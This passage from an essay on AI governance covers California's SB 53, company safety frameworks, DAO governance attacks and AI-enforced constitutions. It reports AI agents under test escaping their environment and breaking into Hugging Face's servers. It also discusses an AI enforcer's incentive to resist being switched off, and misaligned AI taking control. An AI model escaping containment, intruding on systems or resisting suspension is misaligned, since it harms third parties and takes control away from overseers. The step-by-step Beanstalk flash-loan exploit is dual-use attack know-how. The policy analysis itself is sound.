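The second accusation came in September. In May OpenAI had published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the EU Code's four risks and explains how the company will sort models into risk tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning them tiers in any category. It instead assessed them under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss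 of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. The complaint seems strong, since the one thing the law clearly requires is that companies follow their own published procedures, but California has not announced a fine.

Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the statute probably did not cover the policy's promise to pause when Anthropic dropped it. Attaching penalties to a framework gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its ambitious promises in a separate document.

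### The Hugging Face break-in

In the most serious incident so far, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that according to the state, this did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if somebody is killed or injured. Other harm counts only if it reaches the catastrophic scale, and deception counts only if the model used it against its own developer and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

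SB 53 was supposed to avoid fixed rules that fail to serve their purpose, but its definition of an incident is one. The legislature fixed that definition while leaving the frameworks open to revision, and the annual review doesn't cover the definition. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for break-ins of this kind. A company that has already paid for better monitoring has good reason to want the law to require it of rivals.

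California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did act, mainly under much older laws. He opened an investigation in August, described in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026), and sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up the profits from them. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Department of Justice) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

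The case gives some support to Dickinson and Frazier, who prefer old, general standards to new AI statutes. Courts can apply nuisance law without defining a frontier model, but there must be a nuisance, and a court can act only after somebody has been put at risk.

### How much does a self-written rule bind?

Critics say that a duty is hardly a duty if the company bound by it can rewrite its content. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and not violate it or lie about it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now think companies' safety commitments are worthless.

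Defenders answer that publicity does much to hold companies to account. When Anthropic dropped its pause, newspapers reported it and the company had to defend the decision in detail. The Midas Project could spot the missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had published the procedure it was supposed to follow. Published promises can also support a claim under consumer law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public with its assurances about safety and broke its own internal policies. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters see the law as a first step towards transparency. A related argument in the law's text is that companies were already publishing frameworks, but not consistently enough.

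Another argument for letting companies write the content is that companies and regulators can learn what works. Companies copy each other's thresholds and tests, and regulators can see which ones fail. A law that copied Anthropic's 2023 policy would have frozen a testing schedule that Anthropic revised a year later.

The record fits both sides' claims, which are mostly about different things. Disclosure made retreats visible and somewhat embarrassing but prevented none of those described here. It binds companies fairly weakly and works best on those that care about their reputation for safety. The companies most likely to abuse their power may care less. Disclosure also has limits when a company resists. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted copies of its external communications.

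Self-written frameworks also can't solve the problem that Anthropic and OpenAI both cited. Suppose three developers would each accept a rule requiring a pause at some threshold, provided that it bound the other two. If each writes its own framework, none will promise to pause, even though all three would vote for the common rule. SB 53 applies to every large developer, so it could have assured each one that its competitors were bound too, but it lets each company write its own content. Legislators can use Anthropic's list of recommendations for the industry to see which rules at least one leading company says it would accept if everyone had to follow them.

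### Adding force

Several changes would make these laws harder to escape without having legislators write the technical content:

- Advance notice. A company would publish any loosening 60 days before it took effect instead of up to 30 days afterwards. Tightening could take effect immediately.
- No changes in the middle of a test. A model would stay under the version in force when the company began its final evaluations, so nobody could adjust a standard just before a model had to meet it.
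- Outside approval of loosening. A regulator or an independent panel would have to agree.
- Strict reading. Courts usually interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a statute could apply the same principle to safety frameworks. "Ambiguous" would then stop being a defence.
- More enforcers. Under the Clean Air Act, citizens can sue over missed deadlines, while under SB 53 everything depends on one elected official.
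- A minimum floor, such as the EU Code's list of risks that every framework must cover.

Approval is the strongest of these and the hardest to arrange. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns, about a proposed set of federal requirements, that outside audits depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet. Without them, an approver would have to trust the company's own tests. A captured approver does limited damage if its consent is needed only for loosening. If it approved everything a favored company wanted, the public would be about as protected as it is under SB 53 today. It could also punish a company it disliked by refusing sound corrections, so the company should be able to appeal to a court.

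If lawmakers adopt approval and notice alone, companies will promise less to begin with because they know a promise will be hard to loosen later. The separate compliance documents suggest that companies already think this way. The floor addresses this by limiting how little a company can promise at the start, and the other devices can then make it slower to withdraw anything it adds.

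## When AI shifts power or enforces the procedure

People who draft amendment rules, vetoes and review clauses usually assume that the parties will keep roughly the power they had when they agreed, and that fallible people will carry out the procedure. Advanced AI could make either assumption false. It could make one party so strong that it no longer needs the others' consent, or enforce a procedure so reliably that nobody can get around it, even when the procedure is faulty.

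### The monarchy that refuses to reform

In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked which constitutions last when people look ahead. Under Barberà and Jackson's test of self-stability, a rule fails if enough voters prefer another one. Acemoglu and colleagues add that a new constitution changes who makes later decisions. In their model, a constitution is stable unless a group strong enough to replace it would prefer another constitution that is itself stable.

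One of their examples is a kingdom with an elite and a middle class. Under a constitutional monarchy, the middle class feels secure enough to invest, which makes both groups richer, but it also gains the power to choose the next constitution. It would choose democracy, and the elite would lose its privileges. With illustrative numbers:

| Constitution | Elite gets per period | Middle class gets per period | Who decides what comes next |
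|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | 2 | 1 | Elite |
| Constitutional monarchy | 4 | 3 | Middle class |
| Democracy | 1 | 5 | Middle class |

A short-sighted elite would reform at once and double its income. An elite that looks ahead knows that it would get 4 for one period and 1 in every period after that, whereas if it refuses it gets 2 for ever. If δ is the weight it gives each period relative to the one before, the totals are:

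Refuse: 2 ÷ (1 − δ)

Reform: 4 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Refusing is better whenever δ is above two thirds. At δ = 0.9, for example, refusing is worth 20 and reforming 13.

The refusal hurts both sides. A permanent constitutional monarchy would give the elite 40 and the middle class 30, compared with 20 and 10 under absolutism. The middle class would like to promise to stop there. But the elite knows that once the middle class had the power to introduce democracy, it would prefer to do so, because it would get 5 rather than 3.

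This is a problem for the procedural reply, which treats openness to revision as something everybody should welcome. People who expect to lose power have good reason to fear it. A small country that expects the leading AI states to dominate the revision process in ten years may refuse to join an agreement that is open to revision, even if it likes every rule in the first version. It will want substantive guarantees, such as a fixed share of the benefits. A country that expects to dominate will be happy to sign, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that the procedure is fair.

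With the same numbers, the elite can accept the reform without a guarantee that it will last forever. At δ = 0.9, it accepts if the constitutional monarchy is certain to last four periods, or if it sees at least a 26% chance that the middle class will leave the arrangement alone permanently, because that outcome is so much better than absolutism. This supports agreeing early, while the parties are still unsure who will end up strong.

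### A veto against someone who can ignore it

The obvious fix for the monarchy, a clause that allows democracy only with the elite's consent, works only if the middle class obeys it. If the middle class controls the taxes and the army, it can introduce democracy anyway. The outcome in the model depends on who can actually bring about a change, whatever the text requires.

A veto restrains a stronger party only while that party would lose more than it gains by ignoring the veto. Suppose a leading AI state would gain 3 units a year by overriding its partners, and that they could impose losses of 10 units a year by withholding chips, trade and skilled staff. If AI lets the state replace 30% of what it still needs from them each year, those losses fall to 7 in the second year, then 4.9, 3.4 and 2.4. The veto holds for four years and fails in the fifth, even though nobody has amended the rules.

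Unanimity clauses are therefore a weak protection against a growing capability gap. They bind only the parties that could not have defied them, and they slow down corrections in the meantime. A veto lasts longer if its holder controls something the stronger party can't easily replace, which is why MacAskill proposes splitting a model's weights between founders and spreading the data centres across their territory.

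### The Beanstalk attack

Control of a procedure can also shift within seconds. Beanstalk, a project on the Ethereum blockchain, issues a digital currency called Bean that is meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited money in Beanstalk received votes in proportion, and the software automatically carried out whatever they approved. Organisations that work this way are called decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. According to Beanstalk's documentation, its proposals were "entirely on-chain and autonomous" before an attack on the project.

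A change could take effect in two ways. Ordinarily the software carried it out only after voting had closed. In an emergency, a proposal with two thirds of the votes could take effect immediately, provided that a day had passed since somebody filed it. The security analyst gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, describes how an attacker used the emergency route in April 2022:

1. The attacker filed a proposal to transfer the project's funds to the attacker, and another to donate $250,000 in Bean to Ukraine.
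2. A day later, the attacker borrowed just over $1 billion in flash loans. These need no collateral because the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction as if it had never happened.
3. The attacker deposited the money in Beanstalk and so got more than two thirds of the votes.
4. The attacker triggered the emergency route, and the software handed over the funds.
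5. The attacker withdrew the deposit, repaid the loans and kept the rest.

Everything after the first step happened in a single transaction on 17 April. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement from the project's developers, puts the theft at about $77 million in assets other than Bean. The analytics company PeckShield's higher estimate of $182 million, reported in Morris's *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (2022), also counts Bean. The developers later destroyed the Bean still in the attacker's account.

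Beanstalk had a delay, but it came before the decisive votes instead of after them. If the software had waited even an hour between the vote and the transfer, the attacker could not have repaid the flash loans in time. The attacker would have needed an ordinary loan, and lenders would have wanted about a billion dollars in collateral. The interest would hardly have mattered, since borrowing a billion dollars for a week at 5% a year costs about $1 million. Depositors would also have had a chance to see the result and withdraw their money.

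A delay helps only if somebody uses it to examine the proposal. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the one-day wait gave people little to examine, because the attacker hadn't yet published the code that the main proposal would run. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 28 attacks and incidents at DAOs, describes an attacker on the Synthetify project who filed more than twenty spam proposals over two months to check whether anyone was watching. Nobody else voted on them, and the proposal that took the money then passed unopposed after a seven-day voting period. Across the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, holders used an average of 5% of all tokens to vote.

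The Indexed Finance case shows a delay working. In November 2023 an attacker bought enough votes to pass a proposal that would have given them control of the project's funds. A day earlier, the community had filed a proposal to lock up the money permanently. The attacker had bought the votes too late to use them against this proposal, which would have taken effect first. Both sides were about to lose the money, so the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

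That defence worked because the project counted only the votes people held when voting opened. Beanstalk adopted a similar rule after its own attack. Under Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022), voting power depends on what people held at the time of the proposal. A group of seven signers, due to grow to nine, must also check each change, and five must approve it before it takes effect. They may refuse a result obtained with a flash loan or another attack on the voting.

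This makes capture harder, but it gives the signers a veto over every correction. They are anonymous, even to one another, and the project's founders choose them. Part of the project's appeal had been that nobody had to trust a committee, and it gave that up.

The same rules make sense for AI treaties that weight votes by money or computing power. Under MacAskill's draft for an AGI project, for example, countries could buy shares that carry votes, so the treaty should count only shares that a country held well before a proposal. Neither this rule nor a delay stops somebody whose advantage lasts. A flash loan disappears when the transaction ends, but a state with a real lead in AI can wait out a six-month delay, and its partners may already be unable to prevent the change.

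### Learning what a procedure lets through

A new government can also defeat an inherited procedure by finding out exactly which actions it lets through. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models what happens after a government brings AI into routine administration. To defend AI-assisted decisions in court, officials need stable criteria and standard records, so they build a review process that passes or flags each action. This helps overseers catch violations, but a later government that wants to weaken the constraints on its power can use the same process to test one version of an action after another and keep whatever passes.

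Peterson's example is a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In an ordinary agency, the leader has to persuade many officials, and some will refuse or talk to the press. If the agency relies on a language model for review, officials loyal to the leader can keep rewriting their submissions until the model accepts them.

The core of the model is a search. Each attempt has a probability ρ of passing review and being harmful enough to matter, and a probability ψ of then surviving long enough to have an effect. With M attempts at each of N decision points, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

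1 − (1 − ρψ)^(M × N)

Suppose ρ is 1%, ψ is 20%, and the leader makes 50 attempts at each of 20 decision points. Each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, but the chance that at least one works is 86%. If the procedure allows five attempts at each point, that chance falls to 18%. If it still allows 50, but courts reverse harmful actions fast enough to halve ψ, the chance falls to 63%. AI makes M the most worrying number, because a model can write thousands of variants of a decree in an afternoon.

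According to Peterson, standardising review therefore helps at first but can later do harm. Early rules and records stop blatant abuse. After that, further standardisation prevents little more abuse but makes the boundary even easier to learn. Peterson distinguishes making decisions visible to overseers, which reduces the risk, from making approval criteria uniform and reusable, which raises it. Reforms usually do both at once.

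This is a formal model without data, and its conclusion depends on how much standardisation helps people search for loopholes. Peterson accepts that clear rules can also shrink the grey area, possibly by enough to cancel the effect. The problem still seems real, and it makes amendment procedures harder to design. Drafters want clear lines between amendments and technical updates, and between tightening and loosening, to reduce disputes, but those lines also make it easier for a patient lawyer with an AI system to search for loopholes.

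Peterson's safeguards carry over fairly directly. The procedure could limit how many times a party may ask for a ruling on whether its proposal counts as an amendment, and publish the rejected versions so that opponents can see what the party was looking for. One body should give the rulings and another should put changes into effect. A court should be able to reverse a wrong ruling quickly, even after the change has taken effect.

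### Amendment speed and the pace of AI

Peterson also warns that governments can expand their use of AI faster than they can pass the laws, hire the independent staff and set up the remedies needed to control it. Amendment procedures have the same problem with AI progress in general. The research organisation METR estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress seemed to have sped up since 2024, so seven months is a cautious figure. At that rate, several of the changes described in earlier sections compare as follows:

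| Change | Approximate time | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary's seventeenth amendment, from bill to signature | 1 month | 1.1 times |
| An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, from notice to effect | 6 months | 1.8 times |
| The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, from proposal to effect | 8 months | 2.2 times |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to adoption | 38 months | 43 times |
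| Intelsat's permanent agreements, from conference to effect | 48 months | 116 times |

These times don't include noticing a problem and drafting a response. In 2026, OpenAI went from a model it rated high-risk for cyberattacks to one it rated Critical, its highest level, in about seven months. An amendment on the Omnibus's timetable would have arrived after the danger it was meant to address. If AI systems take over more of the research that improves them, amendments could fall further behind.

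Making amendment faster mostly helps whoever already holds the votes. The fastest change in the table was one that a single party had the votes to pass alone, and Beanstalk's emergency route took a day. That route was dangerous because it allowed any change, including a transfer of the whole fund. Beanstalk's signers can now pause the software without a vote, which is much safer because a pause moves no money, although only the signers can lift it.

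An AI treaty could draw the same distinction. A few members could immediately stop a type of training run or deployment, and the stop would end after, say, 60 days unless the ordinary procedure confirmed it. Members could not use this fast route to loosen a limit, change who votes or transfer control of a model. A hostile member could still use it to harass a rival, so the treaty should limit how often the same members can use it.

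### AI that upholds a constitution

In the opposite case, nobody can defy the procedure because AI systems enforce it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. They expect this to work because AGI could remove the usual reasons why institutions decay:

- **Lost meaning.** Written rules become ambiguous as circumstances change. An institution could store whole AI minds that understand what the rules mean and consult them about new cases. Error correction would keep the stored copies exact, and copies in many places would survive local disasters.
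- **Disloyal staff.** People have ambitions of their own. AI systems could care only about the institution's goals, and their makers could test them in simulated crises first.
- **Drift.** An AI system's values might shift as it learns. The institution could restart an original copy for important decisions, or let many copies with different experiences vote.
- **Overthrow.** An institution with unchallenged military and economic power could use loyal AI systems to watch for anyone building a rival.

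MacAskill applies the argument to constitutions in Forethought's essay on path-dependence. In his scenario, a dominant country or coalition would train an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. It would either put that AGI in charge or design every police and military system to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. The country or coalition would also store copies of the AGI and reload the original from time to time to check that the working systems had stayed faithful. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

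Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way, even without a dominant power. Each would have to verify that all of the other's police and military AI followed the treaty. To do that, people would need to understand the internal workings of AI systems much better than they do now.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such institutions are feasible but don't predict that people will build them. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend. If developers never learn to do this, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI is more likely to take control than human politics is to continue as usual. Their argument also assumes that the institution starts with overwhelming power. Still, each step of the argument is plausible on its own, and an institution that lasted less than a million years could easily outlast everyone who wrote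 its rules.

Reliable enforcement would solve the problem of the monarchy, because the middle class could make a promise it could not break. The elite would get 40 instead of 20, and the middle class 30 instead of 10. MacAskill expects countries to want some AI-enforced treaties because both sides could avoid the waste of conflict. Finnveden and colleagues add that some kinds of stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

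### How a flaw becomes permanent

When humans enforce the rules, people can escape a bad amendment rule by ignoring it. Americans abandoned the Articles of Confederation this way in 1787. Ethereum's users did something similar in 2016, after an attacker exploited a loophole in The DAO, an early investment fund, to take about $50 million. The fund's code allowed this, but most of Ethereum's community switched to a version of the blockchain on which the theft had never happened. They could do so because they controlled the computers that ran the software.

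An AI enforcer with control of the police and the army would remove that option. Suppose a constitution contains a bad amendment rule, and each year there is a 1% chance that people will replace it by going around it. The rule then has a 37% chance of lasting a century. If perfect enforcement cuts the annual chance to one in a million, the rule has a 99.99% chance of lasting a century and a 99% chance of lasting ten thousand years.

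A flawed amendment rule could be too hard to satisfy. If an agreement requires the consent of six of its nine founders, and four of them later merge with other countries or cease to exist, a strict enforcer would have to reject every amendment from then on. A human court would probably find a way to allow amendments. The rule could also be too easy to satisfy. If one party met the threshold by intimidating legislators, as the Nazis did to pass the Enabling Act, an enforcer that checked only the count would impose the result, and there would be no officials left who might refuse.

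Defenders can reply that an AGI intelligent enough to run a state would understand what the drafters meant. It might recognise that a requirement for six of nine founders assumed that there would be nine. That is a good answer to slips in the drafting, but it doesn't help when the drafters meant something mistaken. Reloading the original AGI makes that problem worse. Madison and Hamilton lived with slavery and never considered votes for women, and a court that judged as they did would have defended their views against two centuries of moral progress. The frozen-rules objection is strongest here, because the enforcer would preserve the drafters' understanding as well as their words.

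Majority voting among copies doesn't help either. If eleven copies each misjudge 1% of cases independently, the majority is wrong in about one case in two billion, but if they all share a flaw, the majority is wrong whenever one copy is. In a comment on Finnveden and colleagues' summary, Wei Dai raised the related possibility that an AI system might find an argument convincing only because of a weakness in reasoning that every system in the civilisation shares, and so gradually start to pursue something its founders never intended. Finnveden broadly agreed that this would be an open question for any society that wants to keep thinking about its values. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AI systems review it.

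### What an AI enforcer would need

The monarchy example suggests that the term of AI enforcement should be short. The elite needed only four periods of certainty to accept the reform, so a permanent guarantee would be far stronger than the bargain required. MacAskill also notes that AI-enforced treaties need not last indefinitely. When the term ends, the rules should stay in force and human courts and officials should take over enforcement, so that nobody can escape a safeguard by waiting. The state would therefore have to keep enough trained judges and police to do this. Terms should also have a fixed length, because terms that grow with each renewal could reach lock-in escape velocity.

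The enforcer also needs an amendment route that can't close. The constitution could count only founders that still exist, and allow a slow alternative to the normal threshold. In the earlier example of nine voters, requiring seven votes passes 74% of sound corrections and 0.4% of harmful changes. Requiring six votes on three occasions passes 76% of sound corrections and 0.002% of harmful changes, if the votes are independent. Most people would vote the same way each time, so the real benefit would be smaller. But if the votes were five years apart, a party would have to keep its majority for ten years to force a change through, so a sudden advantage like the Beanstalk attacker's would not be enough. The route would be too slow for urgent corrections, so it should only supplement the normal one.

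Some people outside the system must also be able to stop it. Anyone who could give the enforcer new instructions would effectively hold all of its power, so the emergency control should only suspend enforcement and return it to human officials. Several independent holders should have to act together to use the control, for the same reasons that apply to the kill switches in MacAskill's AGI project. The enforcer must also have no goal that would lead it to resist suspension. This is hard to achieve because a system that cares only about upholding the constitution has an obvious reason to prevent people from turning it off. The constitution would therefore have to require the system to obey a valid suspension.

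Any check for drift should compare the system with the constitution as amended, including people's reasons for the amendments. If the copies disagree, they should refer the question to a human court. Finnveden and colleagues mention that a cautious institution might instead shield its AI systems from whatever made them disagree, or even halt progress in philosophy to avoid drift. That would protect the original values by keeping people from discovering that those values were wrong. Several developers should build the copies separately, to reduce the chance of a shared flaw and make it harder for any one developer to hide a secret loyalty in the whole system.

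Unlike the drafters of earlier constitutions, the drafters of this rule could test it before giving the enforcer any power. They could run the system through thousands of simulated crises, such as a founder's disappearance, a bought majority or a disputed election, and see which amendments it accepted. They should have people try to break the rule during these tests, and publish the failures. Tests would be much less useful for situations nobody thought to simulate, so the enforcer's first terms should be short, perhaps a year or two, and human officials should still be able to take over at the end of each one.

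## What a procedure cannot leave open

Drafters who entrench only a procedure hope to settle how rules change without deciding what the rules say. American constitutional lawyers have argued about a similar idea since 1980, when John Hart Ely published *Democracy and Distrust*. Ely thought that judges who strike down laws in the name of vaguely worded rights replace the voters' values with their own. He wanted judges to protect the political process instead, by keeping speech and voting open and intervening when prejudice shuts a minority out, and to leave nearly everything else to voters.

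Laurence Tribe argued in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980) that nobody can describe a fair process without making substantive value judgments. Someone has to decide who takes part, on what terms, and which losing groups lost unfairly. Burglars, for instance, are a minority whom legislators treat harshly, but courts shouldn't strike down burglary laws to protect them. To distinguish burglars from a persecuted minority, a judge needs a view on whether burglary is wrong, which the record of the vote doesn't provide.

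### Choosing the voters chooses the result

Suppose five countries set a limit on AI training runs by majority vote, and each likes a limit less the further it is from its own favourite. The country in the middle gets its way, because a majority prefers its limit to any higher one and to any lower one. But which country is in the middle depends on how the treaty counts votes:

| Country | Favourite limit | Share of population | Share of advanced chips |
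|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 5% |
| B | 3 | 35% | 5% |
| C | 4 | 15% | 10% |
| D | 8 | 10% | 35% |
| E | 10 | 20% | 45% |

The limit is 4 if each country has one vote, 3 if votes are allocated by population, and 8 if they are allocated by chips. By choosing the voting rule, the drafters can therefore choose the limit without mentioning one.

So Tribe is right that no procedure is neutral, but this one does leave the result open to new evidence. If new evidence of danger led every country to halve its preferred limit, the resulting limit would halve under all three ways of counting, whereas a limit written into the treaty would stay the same. Defenders of procedural entrenchment can therefore claim that results will change with what people learn, but not that the choice of voters favours nobody.

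### Do later majorities have a right to reopen the question?

In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that taking procedural questions away from voters does harm democracy, though Ely's supporters tend to think otherwise. He imagines that British politicians can't agree on an electoral system, so the exasperated Queen imposes proportional representation by decree, and that it really is the more democratic system. Waldron thinks Britain would still have lost something, because people have as much claim to a say in how they vote as in anything else, and if they choose badly, the mistake is at least their own. New Zealand, by contrast, settled the same question with two referendums and a long public debate.

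He adds that people cannot agree on a procedure by asking which one gives the best results, since a libertarian and a social democrat want different results. He calls this "disagreement all the way down". On this view, if amending an AI treaty requires the consent of seven eighths of its parties, the drafters' views prevail over those of people who had no chance to argue against them.

Stephen Holmes had already defended such constraints in his 1988 essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. He compared constitutional rules to grammar, which restricts speakers but also lets them say things. As Kis (2009) sets out the argument in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, people can't decide anything together until they settle on a procedure for deciding, and they will never get to the substance if that procedure is always up for debate. Founders who make the procedure hard to change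 therefore let later generations make collective decisions they otherwise couldn't.

Waldron replies that settling on a procedure is only a "procedural pre-decision", which rules out no particular outcome. By contrast, Ulysses precommits when he orders his crew to tie him to the mast, because he knows the sirens will drive him out of his mind. A later majority that disagrees with the founders isn't out of its mind, and judges who interpret a vague clause don't have exact orders to follow, as the crew did. To guard against panic, Waldron would rather have a compulsory delay, which leaves the decision with the majority.

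Kis accepts these differences but thinks the case for precommitment still holds. Some procedures are more likely than others to reach correct decisions, and people can often tell which without agreeing on what the correct decisions are. For example, a voter among millions has almost no chance of changing a referendum's result, so has little reason to study the question, while a legislator has time, staff and a vote that might count. People who lose under the better procedure have less reason to suspect the winners rigged it. Kis also points out that Waldron's objections would apply to elected legislatures, which Waldron supports, because legislators can vote against public opinion and don't have to follow voters' instructions.

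Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, thinks that both sides wrongly assume that a commitment is real only if people impose it on themselves. This matters for AI because most people bound by an early treaty will have had no part in writing it. If Rothwell is right, defenders of such a treaty don't need to pretend that later generations agreed to it, but they still have to show that it is fair to those generations.

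Waldron's objection seems very strong against clauses that stop later majorities from choosing a policy, such as Hungary's two-thirds laws on pensions. It is much weaker against a clause that stops a government from using AI systems to cancel the next election, because without that clause there may be no later majority. Waldron also assumes that citizens argue in good faith about justice, which is reasonable for voters but not for somebody planning a coup.

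### Locking something in to keep the future open

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares society to molten glass, which people can shape now but which may soon set. He worries most about value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and stops changing. He argues that preventing this requires locking in some institutions and ideas, which he calls the lock-in paradox. If people leave everything to competition, he expects the cultures that are best at conquest, growth or attracting immigrants to crowd out the others, whether or not their values are better.

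He would therefore protect free speech and stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. Ideally, he would also have a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, perhaps centuries long, for people to debate what a good society looks like before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. A Happier World, a video series inspired by the book, names reason, reflection and empathy as values worth locking in and accepts the paradox.

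In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a central power strong enough to restrain competition and protect a long reflection could itself bring about the lock-in MacAskill fears. He expects values to converge much faster under central regulation than under competition. He also doubts that immortal AI systems would have stable values, since the values of firms, cities and nations change even though these institutions can outlive any person. AIER, a free-market think tank, similarly complains that MacAskill praises the marketplace of ideas and then argues for an "external, managing force".

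In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), Schliesser asks who gave MacAskill and his movement the authority to legislate for humanity. Values such as open-mindedness and moral exploration are not neutral, because many people are closed-minded or dislike moral experiments, and a society that accepted deep disagreement would have to tolerate them too. In an earlier post, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he calls it contentious that society is malleable now and will be rigid later.

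Hanson's objection is strong against the long reflection, because anyone who could hold back every country and company on Earth for centuries would be the most powerful ruler in history. It is weaker against rules that spread power out, since courts can break up a monopoly without running the industry afterwards. Schliesser's objection suggests that a lock-in of openness should protect people's ability to disagree without requiring them to explore new values. But MacAskill makes a good point that there would be less pressure to race if everyone could be sure that nobody would get to lock in their own values. A promise that the leader could revoke would not give that assurance.

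### Mistakes that nobody can revise

The case for leaving rules open assumes that people can fix their mistakes later. For some acts they can't, which gives an argument for fixing a few substantive limits as well:

1. People can use a procedure to correct a mistake only if they still control the procedure afterwards and can still undo or stop the harm.
2. Some acts remove one of these conditions. Giving one person an army of obedient AI systems can end everyone else's control of the procedure. Publishing the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons leaves the procedure alone, but nobody can recall the copies.
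3. The procedure can therefore deal with such acts only in advance.
4. If people decide each case by an ordinary vote, they will sooner or later approve one of these acts by mistake.
5. Forbidding a harmless act by mistake usually costs only a delay.
6. So people should forbid these acts in advance and make the ban much harder to lift than an ordinary rule.

The nine voters in the earlier examples show how much step 4 matters. With a threshold of six, they approve a harmful proposal 2.5% of the time. If the proposal is an ordinary change, they have a 91% chance of reversing it at the next annual vote, so the mistake lasts about thirteen months on average. But if somebody proposes a harmful irreversible act every year for thirty years, they have a 53% chance of approving at least one. A threshold of eight cuts that chance to 1.3%.

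Setting a higher threshold of eight votes for some acts involves more than procedure, because somebody has to list those acts, and the list is a judgement about what people may do.

Step 5 depends on the value of waiting. Suppose an irreversible act has a 70% chance of gaining 100 and a 30% chance of losing 200. Acting now is worth 10 on average. If two years of research would show which outcome to expect, and the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth, waiting is worth 63 on average, because people would go ahead only in the good case. The advantage disappears if the research is unlikely to settle the question, or if the opportunity will be gone in two years.

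Critics can reply that the people who write such a list don't know which acts belong on it, and past cases partly support them. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. The next year a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with strict safety rules, and American officials relaxed their own version within a few years as the evidence became more reassuring. By contrast, around 1930 chemists introduced ozone-damaging chemicals as safe substitutes for poisonous refrigerants. Nobody raised the alarm about ozone until 1974, so a list of irreversible acts drawn up in 1930 would have left out the use of these chemicals.

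This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the list can be complete, but it is weaker against acts that are dangerous because they damage the procedure itself. Drafters don't have to predict the technology to know that taking away people's votes, closing the courts or removing the means of switching a system off makes later correction harder, so they can list those acts now. They can add specific technical acts, such as publishing certain weights, provisionally, and a temporary emergency stop can cover dangers they didn't foresee. The Asilomar rules did little lasting harm because officials could relax them, so every technical entry also needs a workable way to remove it.

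### Clauses that nobody may amend

Eternity clauses go further than any threshold. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law bars any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Parliament has amended other parts of the Basic Law more than sixty times since 1949. As of 2024, the Constitutional Court had never struck down an amendment under the clause. In 2004, it upheld an amendment that let the police bug homes but struck down much of the law that implemented it.

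India's constitution has no such clause. Its Supreme Court created the equivalent in 1973, when it ruled by seven votes to six that parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure". Two years later a lower court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice. Her party controlled parliament, which amended the constitution to put her election beyond the courts' reach. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment during the emergency she had declared, but upheld her election on other grounds.

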